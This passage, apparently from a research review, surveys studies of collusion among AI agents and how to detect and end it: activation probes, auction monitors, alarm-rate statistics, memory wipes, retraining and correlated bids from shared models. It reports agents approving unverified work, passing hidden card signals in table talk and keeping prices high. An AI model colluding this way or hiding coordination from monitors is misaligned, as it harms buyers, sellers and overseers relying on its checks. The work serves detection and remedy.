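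A real monitor knows neither of these things, and its assumptions can reverse the verdict. Compare A–D with another group, E–H, whose scores are 2.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3:

| | Agents A–D | Agents E–H |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Deception Split | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average likelihood ratio if two agents have raised scores | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Average likelihood ratio if only one does | 2.1 | 4.2 |

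A–D is the more suspicious group if the probe reacts to both colluders, but E–H is if it reacts to only one. Rose and colleagues prove that Peak Suspicion is a likelihood-ratio test under one of these assumptions and Deception Split is one under the other. They know of no test that beats all others at every group size and signal strength, and think there probably isn't one. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) describes the same trade-off for long rows of measurements, where searching for the most suspicious stretch is optimal only if a single measurement is raised.

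The best way to combine an agent's scores over time also depends on how often the agents collude. If they collude rarely but give a strong signal when they do, the monitor should use each agent's highest score. If they collude constantly and the signal is weak, it should add up each agent's scores.

### The benchmark and its results

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, with three parts:

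- CORE has 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, including medicine, hiring and finance. Two of the four members try to push the vote towards the worse option.
- TRANSFER has 36 scenarios of six other kinds. In one kind, a reviewer waves through a colleague's flawed code, and in another, two analysts talk up a stock.
- STEGO has 20 games of blackjack in which one player passes hidden information about the cards to a partner during ordinary table talk.

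The researchers ran every scenario with and without colluders, and discarded runs in which the instructed agents didn't really collude. All the training data came from CORE. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst of the five methods on the other two parts, for four models whose weights anyone can download:

| Model | TRANSFER, best | TRANSFER, worst | STEGO, best | STEGO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
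| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The best-method figures of 0.99 to 1.00 on the hidden signal are impressive, but the best method was picked after the results were known, and an operator has to choose one beforehand. Activation Alignment was the best method on both parts for GPT-OSS-20B, yet on TRANSFER with Qwen3-32B it did no better than guessing.

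Reading the table talk was less reliable than using the probes unless the reader had examples of this kind of collusion. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 examples from CORE, the same material used to train the probes, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding games with no false alarms. With examples of card-counting talk, it caught all 20. The probes' advantage is that they worked without being trained on such examples.

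Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents running on Qwen3-32B, the best AUROC on TRANSFER was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many colluded, although detection on STEGO stayed almost perfect. Collusion can also be harder to detect when agents know they are being monitored.

### Collusion without an instruction

Every colluder in NARCBench had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could do well just by recognising the instruction. Rose and colleagues checked that a probe could not separate one half of the honest agents from the other, but this check doesn't rule out that possibility, because neither half had the instruction.

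In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested the possibility by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe built to the NARCBench recipe could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe trained on examples that included refusers reached 1.00, but dropped to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

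The activations seem to contain some trace of the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices distinguished agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73, even without the instruction in view. At a threshold that flags 1% of innocent groups, it caught 45% of the attempts. Probes also detected agents that had acquired a collusive goal through extra training instead of a prompt, with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have partly detected other effects of that training.

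This matters for pricing because Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without being told to collude. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on a game in which collusion also arises without instruction. Two agents check each other's work over ten episodes, but a limit on message length prevents them from sending enough for a proper check. In 229 of 480 episodes, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the agents' written justifications and reflections and found an open admission of the coordination in only 2 of those 229 episodes.

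The probes transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the three methods that use only the agents' scores got between 0.49 and 0.51, which is about chance. The direction learned from instructed colluders therefore could not detect collusion here on its own, and any remaining signal was elsewhere in the activations.

Some of these episodes may not be collusion. Rose and colleagues say the agents might just have judged badly. *PROVE* (2026) uses a version of the same game but applies a stricter rule. It counts an episode as collusive only if both agents approve, which would exclude an agent acting alone.

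Lie detectors have the same weakness. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from true answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the models told unprompted. The unprompted lies were subtler, which may explain part of the gap. None of NARCBench's tasks is a repeated pricing game, so it is unknown how well these probes would detect tacit collusion between sellers.

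### Auctions in which bidders exchange internal states

Some systems let agents pass activations directly to one another, which is faster than writing messages. When such agents bid in an auction, the transcript shows their bids but not what they exchanged. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this case and tested it in simulated auctions.

The monitor learns what innocent exchanges look like and needs no examples of collusion. It checks whether an exchange is unusual, whether it lowers the receiving agent's bids compared with a matched run without the exchange, and whether it contains features that are rare or absent in innocent exchanges. The table compares agents that collude through their internal states with agents that bid independently. A bid is low if it is within 5 credits of the item's base price.

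| Model used by both agents | Monitor's AUROC | Change in seller's revenue, credits | Change in share of low bids, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | −11.78 | +61.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.988 | −11.12 | +62.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.990 | −12.43 | +56.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.994 | −0.62 | +16.7 |

The average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different families, which requires the system to translate one model's activations into the other's format. Both averages also include collusion through written messages. The Vicuna result shows that a monitor can detect an attempt almost perfectly even when the attempt costs the seller almost nothing, so an alarm doesn't indicate how much harm was done.

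The researchers supplied the colluding signal and told the receiving agent to look for its strategic meaning. The experiment therefore shows that such a signal could cost a seller money, but not that bidders would develop one on their own.

The monitor also depends heavily on the matched run. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, the monitor's AUROC was at least 0.917. The comparison with the matched run had a perfect AUROC by itself, while the other two checks scored between 0.50 and 0.67. A platform can make that comparison only if it can replay an agent's decision with the exchange blocked or replaced.

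The 100 bidders formed 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs for exchanging states, but the monitor inspected at most 20 exchanges. The simulation's schedule had already identified the cartel's exchanges, so the monitor never had to search for an unknown group.

### Access to every rival's model

Rose and colleagues assume the monitor can read every agent's activations. A company that runs all the agents can do this, and so could a marketplace that hosted its sellers' agents on its own computers. But competing firms normally run their own models or rent them from different providers, and they have little reason to give a monitor access.

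A provider can monitor its own customers with little extra compute because the model already computes the activations, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out. The same study found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, so they may also fail on pricing agents that read 100 rounds of market history. If one seller rents Gemini while its rival runs DeepSeek, neither provider can see both agents' activations. A regulator without access to activations would have to rely on statistical screens of bids and prices.

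Using different models in one group also limits the choice of method. Activation Alignment cannot directly compare Qwen3-32B, which has 5,120 activations per layer, with a GPT-OSS model that has 2,880. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split need only the probe scores, but each model requires its own probe, and the operator would have to put the scores on a common scale. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary model updates change how many innocent cases exceed a fixed threshold while barely changing the AUROC. The operator would therefore have to recheck the threshold whenever any seller updated its model.

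### How often an alarm would be wrong

On TRANSFER with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. Suppose a regulator applies it once to each of 1,000 markets, of which 20 are colluding:

| | Markets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 20 | 7.6 |
| Honest | 980 | 9.8 |

About 12 of the 20 colluding groups would go undetected, and 56% of the alarms would be false. Because honest markets are so much more common, a third of the alarms would be false even if the monitor detected every colluding group, as Activation Alignment did on STEGO with the same model.

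The 1% is itself uncertain. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the number of independent honest cases, m, that an operator needs to certify a threshold:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the true rate is higher. With δ at 5%, a false-alarm rate of 5% requires 59 honest cases and a rate of 1% requires 299. TRANSFER has 36 honest runs and STEGO has 20. A high AUROC doesn't help with this, because it says little about the few honest cases with the highest scores. In one of Gao's tests of AI agents, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold intended for 5% false alarms.

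Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags an honest market 1% of the time, independently of the others, 30 checks will flag 26% of honest markets at least once, or about 255 of the 980 in the example.

Rose and colleagues describe a remedy for this problem but have not yet tested it at scale. In its simplest form, the monitor multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive checks and raises an alarm only when the product reaches 100. If nobody is colluding, the product averages 1, so it reaches 100 in at most 1% of honest markets, however long the monitoring lasts. If agents A–D produced the same scores at every check, each check would multiply the product by 3.04, and the alarm would come at the fifth. The 1% limit holds only if the likelihood ratios accurately reflect how honest agents' scores behave. An honest agent whose scores are always high could also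 set off the alarm.

### After the alarm

False alarms are easier to tolerate when the penalty is small. In the logit game, each seller earns 11.45 more per round by colluding than by competing. If a monitor flagged 38% of colluding rounds and 1% of competitive ones, a fine of 31 per alarm would cancel that gain. An honest seller would pay 0.31 per round on average, or 1.4% of its profit. If the platform instead excluded sellers at their first alarm, it would remove 95% of honest sellers within 300 rounds. The fine also has to change the agents' behavior, as Garra's penalty did but the Warden's fines apparently did not.

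A platform with enough access could correct the agents directly. Kaur and colleagues reran the cartel members' decisions with neutral instructions or neutral exchanges, and the share of low bids fell by 47.3 percentage points. When they did this for only a quarter of the members and relied on written instructions for the rest, the share fell by 16.2 points. When they used only written instructions, it fell by 2.0 points. In each case, the researchers already knew which bidders belonged to the cartel.

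## Ending collusion that has already formed

The earlier experiments mostly tested whether a remedy prevents collusion, but a platform that acts on an alarm has to end collusion that is already under way. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of language models begin to collude, saved their histories, and tried different remedies on copies of each history.

### Approving work that nobody checked

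The task is the checking game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026) by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang. Rose and colleagues' probes only partly worked on this game. In Cahyono's version, two agents each test a short piece of code and decide whether it contains a bug. They exchange messages of up to 200 characters, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work.

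An agent may accept only if it has received the other agent's complete log, which records every step that agent took. Logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and never fit through the channel, so under this rule the agent can only reject.

The reward favours accepting a partner's work. Each agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's answer correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its own answer correctly. In *PROVE*, which uses the same task, the agents' answers were right 87% of the time. At that rate, an agent's own verdict earns it an average of 8.7 points if it always accepts and 1.3 if it always rejects. An agent that follows the rule and rejects is usually told afterwards that its verdict was wrong. Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and in 93.6% of runs the agents started to accept each other's work without the log. This lets faulty work through, which harms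 anyone who relies on the checks.

### Copies of the same history

Cahyono used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and treated collusion as formed once both agents had accepted in two episodes. This took an average of about six episodes with GPT, three with DeepSeek and seven with Gemini. Cahyono saved 15 histories per model and resumed them under each main remedy, with the same remaining tasks.

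Some pairs start colluding sooner than others, and some make open agreements. If each remedy were tested on different pairs, these differences could be mistaken for effects of the remedy. Starting every remedy from the same histories leaves only the remedy and the randomness in the models' output to differ. Researchers couldn't run this comparison on people, who can't return to an earlier state of mind. However, the histories are not typical, because Cahyono kept only pairs that colluded within ten episodes, and slower pairs may give up collusion more easily.

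### The reward and the memory

The table shows how often both agents accepted over roughly the next five episodes:

| | GPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues, memories kept | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, memories kept | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward continues, memories wiped | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward without telling the agents changed almost nothing. Wiping both memories removed the existing collusion, but new collusion formed while the reward continued, and it formed very quickly with DeepSeek. Only the two changes together kept collusion at zero for all three models.

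The timing of the change therefore matters. Pairs that played without a reward from the beginning never colluded in 150 episodes per model. Removing the reward had no visible effect once the agents remembered being rewarded for accepting.

The silent stop also removed the feedback on verdicts, so the agents saw nothing to contradict what they had learned. In another version, every episode included a notice that rewards had stopped and that the verification rule still applied. Both agents then accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini. Also deleting the instruction to maximise reward left GPT's rate about the same, at 59%.

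An announcement can work better on other tasks. When GPT agents answered questions from a database instead of testing code, collusion remained in 1 of 25 episodes after an announcement, compared with 12 of 25 after a silent stop. This smaller test used five histories.

### A penalty of ten points

Cahyono also kept the reward but deducted 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log. Over four episodes, this had no statistically significant effect:

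| | GPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

According to the explanation, the acceptance broke the rule because the complete log had never arrived. With GPT, this explanation had a much larger effect than the loss of points.

The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. If both agents' answers are right 87% of the time, as in *PROVE*, each agent can expect the following points per episode:

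| | No penalty | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 17.4 | 7.4 |
| It rejects and its partner accepts | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Both reject | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Without a penalty, an agent earns more by accepting, whatever its partner does. The penalty makes rejecting more profitable, but two agents that both accept still earn more than two that both reject, so the task becomes a prisoner's dilemma, like the pricing game. The condition for lasting collusion gives a discount-factor threshold of (10 − 7.4) / (10 − 2.6), or about 0.35, so moderately patient agents could keep colluding. A penalty of about 15 would have removed their joint gain.

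Garra's penalty on high prices was more effective than Cahyono's, but it applied almost from the start of much longer runs. Cahyono's began after collusion had formed and lasted four episodes. The timing, the duration or the task could explain the difference in results.

### Deleting part of the memory

A full wipe also destroys whatever useful experience the agents have gained. Cahyono therefore tried removing one part of the record at the moment the reward silently stopped:

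| Removed from memory | GPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No partial deletion worked for every model, and DeepSeek's collusion survived all of them almost intact.

Deleting the messages was less effective at ending collusion that had begun with an open agreement. Five of the Gemini pairs had made such an agreement, one of them with the words "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". After the deletion, both agents in these pairs accepted in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% in the other ten pairs. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated the agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts. An operator who deletes only the incriminating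 messages may therefore leave the agreement in force.

Private reflections seem to matter more for starting collusion than for keeping it going. *PROVE* reports that 98 of 100 agents running on a Qwen model wrote a reflection relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. In Cahyono's experiment, which used different models, deleting the reflections later did little to end the collusion.

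Another option is to let old memories expire. Using five of the GPT histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only their most recent episodes after the reward had stopped. Agents that remembered two episodes stopped colluding immediately. Those that remembered five colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and in none of the 25 after that. Agents with full memory colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods. The memory of being rewarded sustained the collusion, and the later unrewarded episodes could not sustain it on their own. Limiting memory might be enough to end collusion among GPT agents if the incentive has gone.

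### Replacing one agent

When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a copy that had no memory, the pair no longer colluded, because the new agent never accepted unverified work. But the remaining GPT agent still accepted it in 107 of 146 verdicts, and a notice that its partner was new made almost no difference (106 of 146). The remaining DeepSeek and Gemini agents also kept accepting it. Counting only joint acceptances would hide that one of the two agents was still accepting unverified work.

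If the reward continued, collusion often formed again within five episodes:

| | One agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 runs |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 runs | 4 of 15 runs |

The old colluder clearly influenced the newcomer only with Gemini. Gemini newcomers accepted in 49% of their verdicts, compared with 22% for agents in entirely new pairs. With GPT, collusion seems to have returned sooner mainly because the old colluder was already accepting.

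An operator may be able to find such agents by questioning them, without reading their activations. In a separate test, an auditor asked colluding GPT agents whether the complete log had arrived. They told the truth all 60 times, although a truthful answer made their partner lose 10 points.

### Making the rule possible to follow

Removing the original cause ended collusion most reliably. Cahyono told the agents that the channel had been repaired and could now carry complete logs, then planted faulty work in three episodes. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted it in no cases.

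The agents kept their memories, and nobody had to detect their collusion first. The result also shows that they had not just been accepting work out of habit, since agents that repeated their last verdict would have accepted the faulty work.

However, the experiment's software delivered the faulty work's log, so the agents had the evidence. Repairing a channel helps only if the evidence is sent through it, and in part of the *PROVE* study, agents could send complete logs from the start but often didn't. Before any extra training, they accepted without a complete log in 47.5% of verdicts, or 35% under a looser definition of "complete".

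### Sellers and strangers

Q-learning sellers charge much lower prices when matched with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, then switched off learning and matched sellers from different pairs. The average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also found that collusion broke down when sellers faced new rivals. It returned if the sellers kept learning, but only after many more rounds. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, in which the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered.

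These sellers had learned responses that fitted one particular rival. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each seller see only its own past price, the sellers had to learn simpler strategies, and in some versions of the market, collusion then survived a change of rival. A language model's memory can contain an even more general lesson, such as "a summary is good enough", which applies to any partner.

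The games also differ in whether an agent is worse off for keeping its strategy. A seller that keeps its price high against a cheaper newcomer loses customers, but an agent that keeps accepting loses nothing when its new partner rejects. While the reward lasts, that agent still earns more by accepting. The payoffs, rather than the kind of AI, may therefore explain some of the contrast.

Collusion among people can also outlast the conditions that produced it. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), groups of four sellers chose prices from 0 to 100. After the experimenters stopped them from talking, groups that had been able to talk sold at an average price of 67.0, compared with 6.0 in groups that had never talked.

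Regrouping participants with strangers also made a large difference in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion* (Chowdhury and Crede, 2020), which studied groups of three. After communication ended, the average margin over cost was 5.7 points in groups that stayed together and 2.6 in newly mixed groups, close to the 2.1 in groups that had never communicated. Chowdhury and Crede suggest that barring managers involved in a cartel from their posts could help prevent later collusion. Cahyono's results give less reason to expect the same effect from replacing one AI agent, because the remaining agent may keep its behaviour and memory.

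### From checking code to setting prices

The checking task has no prices, buyers or competing firms. Its agents also start with no reason to betray each other, whereas a colluding seller can gain by undercutting the others. The remedy that worked best has no obvious counterpart in a market, since sellers collude because it is profitable, not because they are unable to obey a rule.

Cahyono ran two small market tests with GPT-6-Luna. In the first, two sellers played Fish and colleagues' pricing game, and three of five markets met the study's definition of collusion, with both prices in a band around the monopoly level. Both sellers stayed in the band for all 30 later rounds when neither was replaced, for 9 of 30 when one was, and for 1 of 30 when both were. Replacement ended the collusion by raising prices, which left buyers worse off. New sellers started near the highest price they had been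 shown, which was above the monopoly price.

The second test used Agrawal and colleagues' double auction. Cahyono removed the chief executive's pressure for high margins and, in one version, also wiped the sellers' memories and messages. Prices did not change, because the sellers read the public record of trades and copied the last price. The test is weak evidence about collusion, since only one of the five sessions had clearly high prices and sellers in this market gain nothing by undercutting. But it shows that a memory reset can fail when agents can still see past prices. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents, for example, see the last 100 rounds of prices, so wiping their notes would still leave them a long record of their own behavior.

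### Changing the record or changing the model

A memory reset changes the text that a model reads. Steering leaves that text in place, including any record of past collusion, and changes how the model processes it. The record might influence the agent again if the owner switched off the steering vector. The sellers that Riemer and colleagues steered had no such record to overcome.

*PROVE* changed the model's weights instead. Training penalised every acceptance without a complete log, even when the partner's work was correct. It also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks, so that they would not get worse at them. With full memory and the same misleading feedback, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an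 untrained agent in the same position.

The trained agents began each run with no history of collusion, so this was again mainly a test of prevention. The results give only a small indication of what happens after a lapse. Untrained agents that had earned a reward for accepting without the log did it again in the next episode 98% of the time. Trained agents did so 44% of the time, but that figure rests on few cases, since they had accepted without the log only 11 times in 200 verdicts.

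## Bidders that run on the same model

Wiping memories and retraining both target learned behavior. But bidders that run on the same language model may cost a seller money without having learned or planned anything together, because their bids rise and fall at the same time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu et al., 2026) shows that this can happen even when each bidder's bids, viewed separately, look exactly as they would under competition.

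### Why the seller loses when bids move together

Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction, and each one's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller receives the higher bid. For any two bids x and y,

higher bid = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2,

which is the average of the two bids plus half the gap between them. The first part averages 1/2 however the bids are related, so the seller's revenue depends on the gap.

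| How the bids are related | Average gap | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Opposed (one bids x when the other bids 1 − x) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If two bidders who bid independently start making identical bids, the seller loses a quarter of its revenue, even though each bidder makes every bid as often as before and so has the same average bid. Taking turns bidding high would help the seller. Bidding rings profit from taking turns only because the chosen winner also bids low, which changes the winner's own bidding record.

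The bidders usually gain what the seller loses, and sometimes more. Xu and colleagues simulated bidders who add random noise to a competitive bid. With two bidders and no outsiders, a correlation of 0.9 in the noise cut revenue by 0.015 in one setting and raised the bidders' combined profit by 0.040. The bidders gained more than the seller lost because shared noise hardly affects which bid is higher, so the item goes more often to the bidder who values it more. Matching bids can also lower the bidders' profit. When two bidders who each value the item at 1 face an outsider who always bids 0.9, they win less often if their bids are equal, and their combined profit falls from 0.0093 to 0.0050.

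### What one bidder's record leaves out

Two firms could deliberately match their bids without exchanging messages during the auction. They would share a secret key beforehand, and each would combine it with the public auction number to compute the same random-looking number, then shift its bid accordingly. Two copies of one language model might match their bids by accident, since they read the same data and may misjudge it in the same direction.

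The shared number is new in every auction, so its effect on one bidder's record looks like ordinary variation. The record has the same statistical properties whether or not the bidder is matching a rival, so a regulator's test that wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will also flag only 5% of matching bidders. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any test of a single bidder's record, however long the record is and however closely the bids match. In their simulations, audits that check whether a bidder could have earned more by bidding differently also failed.

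The proof requires the shared number to be fresh each round. When the researchers let it partly persist from one round to the next, a bidder's consecutive bids became correlated, with a correlation of 0.40 in one case, and a test of that bidder's record alone could detect this.

Comparing two bidders works better. The regulator removes the part of each bid that public information explains, then measures the correlation between the two bidders' residuals. In simulations, this method had a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of about 3.1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds, which is 0.22 after 200 rounds and 0.022 after 20,000. Comparisons of this kind have also identified real cartels. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021) trained an image-recognition network on graphs that plot one firm's bids against other firms' in Japanese and Swiss procurement, and it classified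 new graphs with generally high accuracy.

### Sixty bidders on twenty models

Xu and colleagues looked for accidental matching by giving each of twenty language models from nineteen developers three different prompts, which made 60 bidding agents. All of them bid on the same simulated orders in a first-price auction, for 200 rounds at each of five temperature settings.

Each order had six features, such as its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. Two agents that both bid more for a large order are only reacting to the same fact, so the researchers removed what these features explained, using three increasingly strict methods. At a temperature of 0.3, the remaining correlations were:

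| What the method accounts for | Same model, different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with their squares and combinations | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

The 0.053 is an average across models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.078. Results varied by developer, from −0.05 to 0.17.

A correlation of 0.053 would cost a seller little. If two bidders have the same expected bid and their residuals follow a normal distribution, the highest bid exceeds the expected bid by √((1 − ρ)/π) standard deviations on average, where ρ is the correlation. This is 0.564 for independent bids and 0.549 at a correlation of 0.053, so the seller loses about 1.5% of one standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.9, the seller would lose 39% of one standard deviation. Xu and colleagues don't estimate the loss in this experiment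 because the figure changes about tenfold with the method used to remove the features.

The choice of method matters because bidders may agree when they respond to the same information, and an auditor can mistake that agreement for a shared error. Sheng and Guo (2026), in *Beyond Independent Values*, simulated advertising auctions in which language models bid for different brands after reading the same conversation and the same signal about demand. The bids of two brands had a correlation of 0.78 when the prompts told the agents to judge the conversation, and 0.06 when the prompts told them to calculate. An auditor who could not see the demand signal might mistake the 0.78 correlation for coordination. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost vanish when the analyst changes the definition of independence.

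The near-zero correlation between different models may not hold everywhere either. According to Xu and colleagues, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three independently developed models. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because forecasts have a correct answer that all good models approach, while bids do not. But the twenty models in their own study were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), agents' behaviour became more correlated as the models became more capable. Bids from today's strongest models could therefore be more correlated, even when the models come from different developers.

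### Does a higher temperature separate the bids?

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Near 0 it almost always takes the most probable next word, and at higher settings it more often takes others. Copies of one model should therefore agree less as the temperature rises, and on the whole they did:

| Temperature | Same-model correlation, two features removed | Same-model correlation, strictest method | 95% interval, strictest method |
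|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.147 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 |

Under the strictest method, the interval excludes zero only at the 0.3 setting, which was also used for the headline result.

Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002 for the temperature trend in their abstract, but they write in their introduction that the trend is not significant at the conventional level with five temperature points. The two statements rest on different tests. For the first, the researchers used every pair of agents, shuffled the temperature labels within each developer, and found that the shuffled data rarely showed so steep a decline. The second uses only the five averages and gives a p-value of 0.083. Five points can't show much, since even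 a perfectly ordered decline would have a p-value of 0.017, and here the last two are slightly out of order. The first test deserves more weight because it uses far more of the data. The correlation probably does fall with temperature in these models, but its size at each setting is uncertain.

### Matching bids on Ethereum

Xu and colleagues next asked whether a regulator could find matching bidders in a live market. On the blockchain Ethereum, companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added to the chain. The seller is the participant whose turn it is to add a block, and the bids are public. The data cover 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days. These builders do not use language models, so the data show how closely ordinary bidders match but not how shared models affect an auction.

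Among pairs of ordinary bidders that had met in at least 1,000 auctions, the most similar 5% had residual correlations above 0.909. Some of these pairs were one operator bidding under two names, which is lawful. Excluding the known cases lowered the cutoff to 0.81, and also excluding pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time lowered it to 0.50. A screen allowed to wrongly flag only 5% of honest pairs would need a threshold at least this high, far above the same-model correlation of 0.053.

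Longer monitoring would not help. Among 55 pairs that shared at least 3,000 auctions, using 3,000 rounds instead of 100 reduced the level expected by chance from 0.153 to 0.028, but reduced the observed level only from 0.910 to 0.893. However, nobody has shown that the remaining pairs are honest. If some of them collude, these figures overstate the true threshold.

The researchers then estimated how much a group of bidders could take from sellers by matching just closely enough to stay under the threshold:

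| Bidders in the group | Seller's loss at a correlation of 0.50 | Seller's loss at a correlation of 0.905 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 10.6% |

The higher correlation is the threshold before the timing filter. Sellers in this data received 103.2 ether a day, so a group of five would cost them about 5 to 11 ether a day. These figures are for a hypothetical group, and the study did not find a real one.

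### Counting operators instead of proving a conspiracy

Five pairs of bidders, each pair belonging to a single operator, had correlations of up to 0.992 and hardly ever outbid each other. A screen designed to catch a conspiracy would have flagged these lawful bidders first. Xu and colleagues therefore propose that regulators count the independent operators in a market instead of trying to distinguish conspirators from lawful bidders that share an operator.

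The Herfindahl index measures concentration as the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n firms of equal size, so dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. Here a bidder's share is the fraction of the time it held the leading bid.

| What counts as one bidder | Number of bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
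|---|---|---|---|
| Each bidding name | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Each known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Each operator, merged with others that bid alike | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

So a market that seems to have 40 competitors is about as concentrated as one with four. The count covers a single day and requires some knowledge of who operates which bidders. When the researchers grouped bidders by behaviour alone, one setting split one operator's five names across groups and merged two operators that other records list separately.

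*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) found that ownership records can also give the wrong count of independent bidders in Australia's electricity market. Large batteries there sell stored power in auctions held every five minutes, and software from an outside provider usually writes the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run about two-thirds of the battery capacity whose provider is known. In July 2025 the market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries held. Among pairs of batteries in the same region, the correlation in when they changed their bids then rose from 0.216 to 0.354 if they shared a provider and stayed near zero if they didn't.

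Shared forecasts could explain that pattern, so Eschenbaum also recalculated the auction results with altered bids to see whether any battery had passed up a profit. In the evening peak, batteries held back power they could have sold profitably when selling it would have reduced the earnings of rival-owned batteries on the same software. They did this only where one software provider ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. Eschenbaum estimates that this cost consumers $5.5 million a year. An authority that counted owners would have treated these batteries as independent competitors.

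### Is it collusion?

Like collusion, matching bids give rivals better terms at the seller's expense. Firms that share a secret key have agreed to coordinate, so they are plainly colluding, but if two firms have only bought the same model, neither may know that their bids match.

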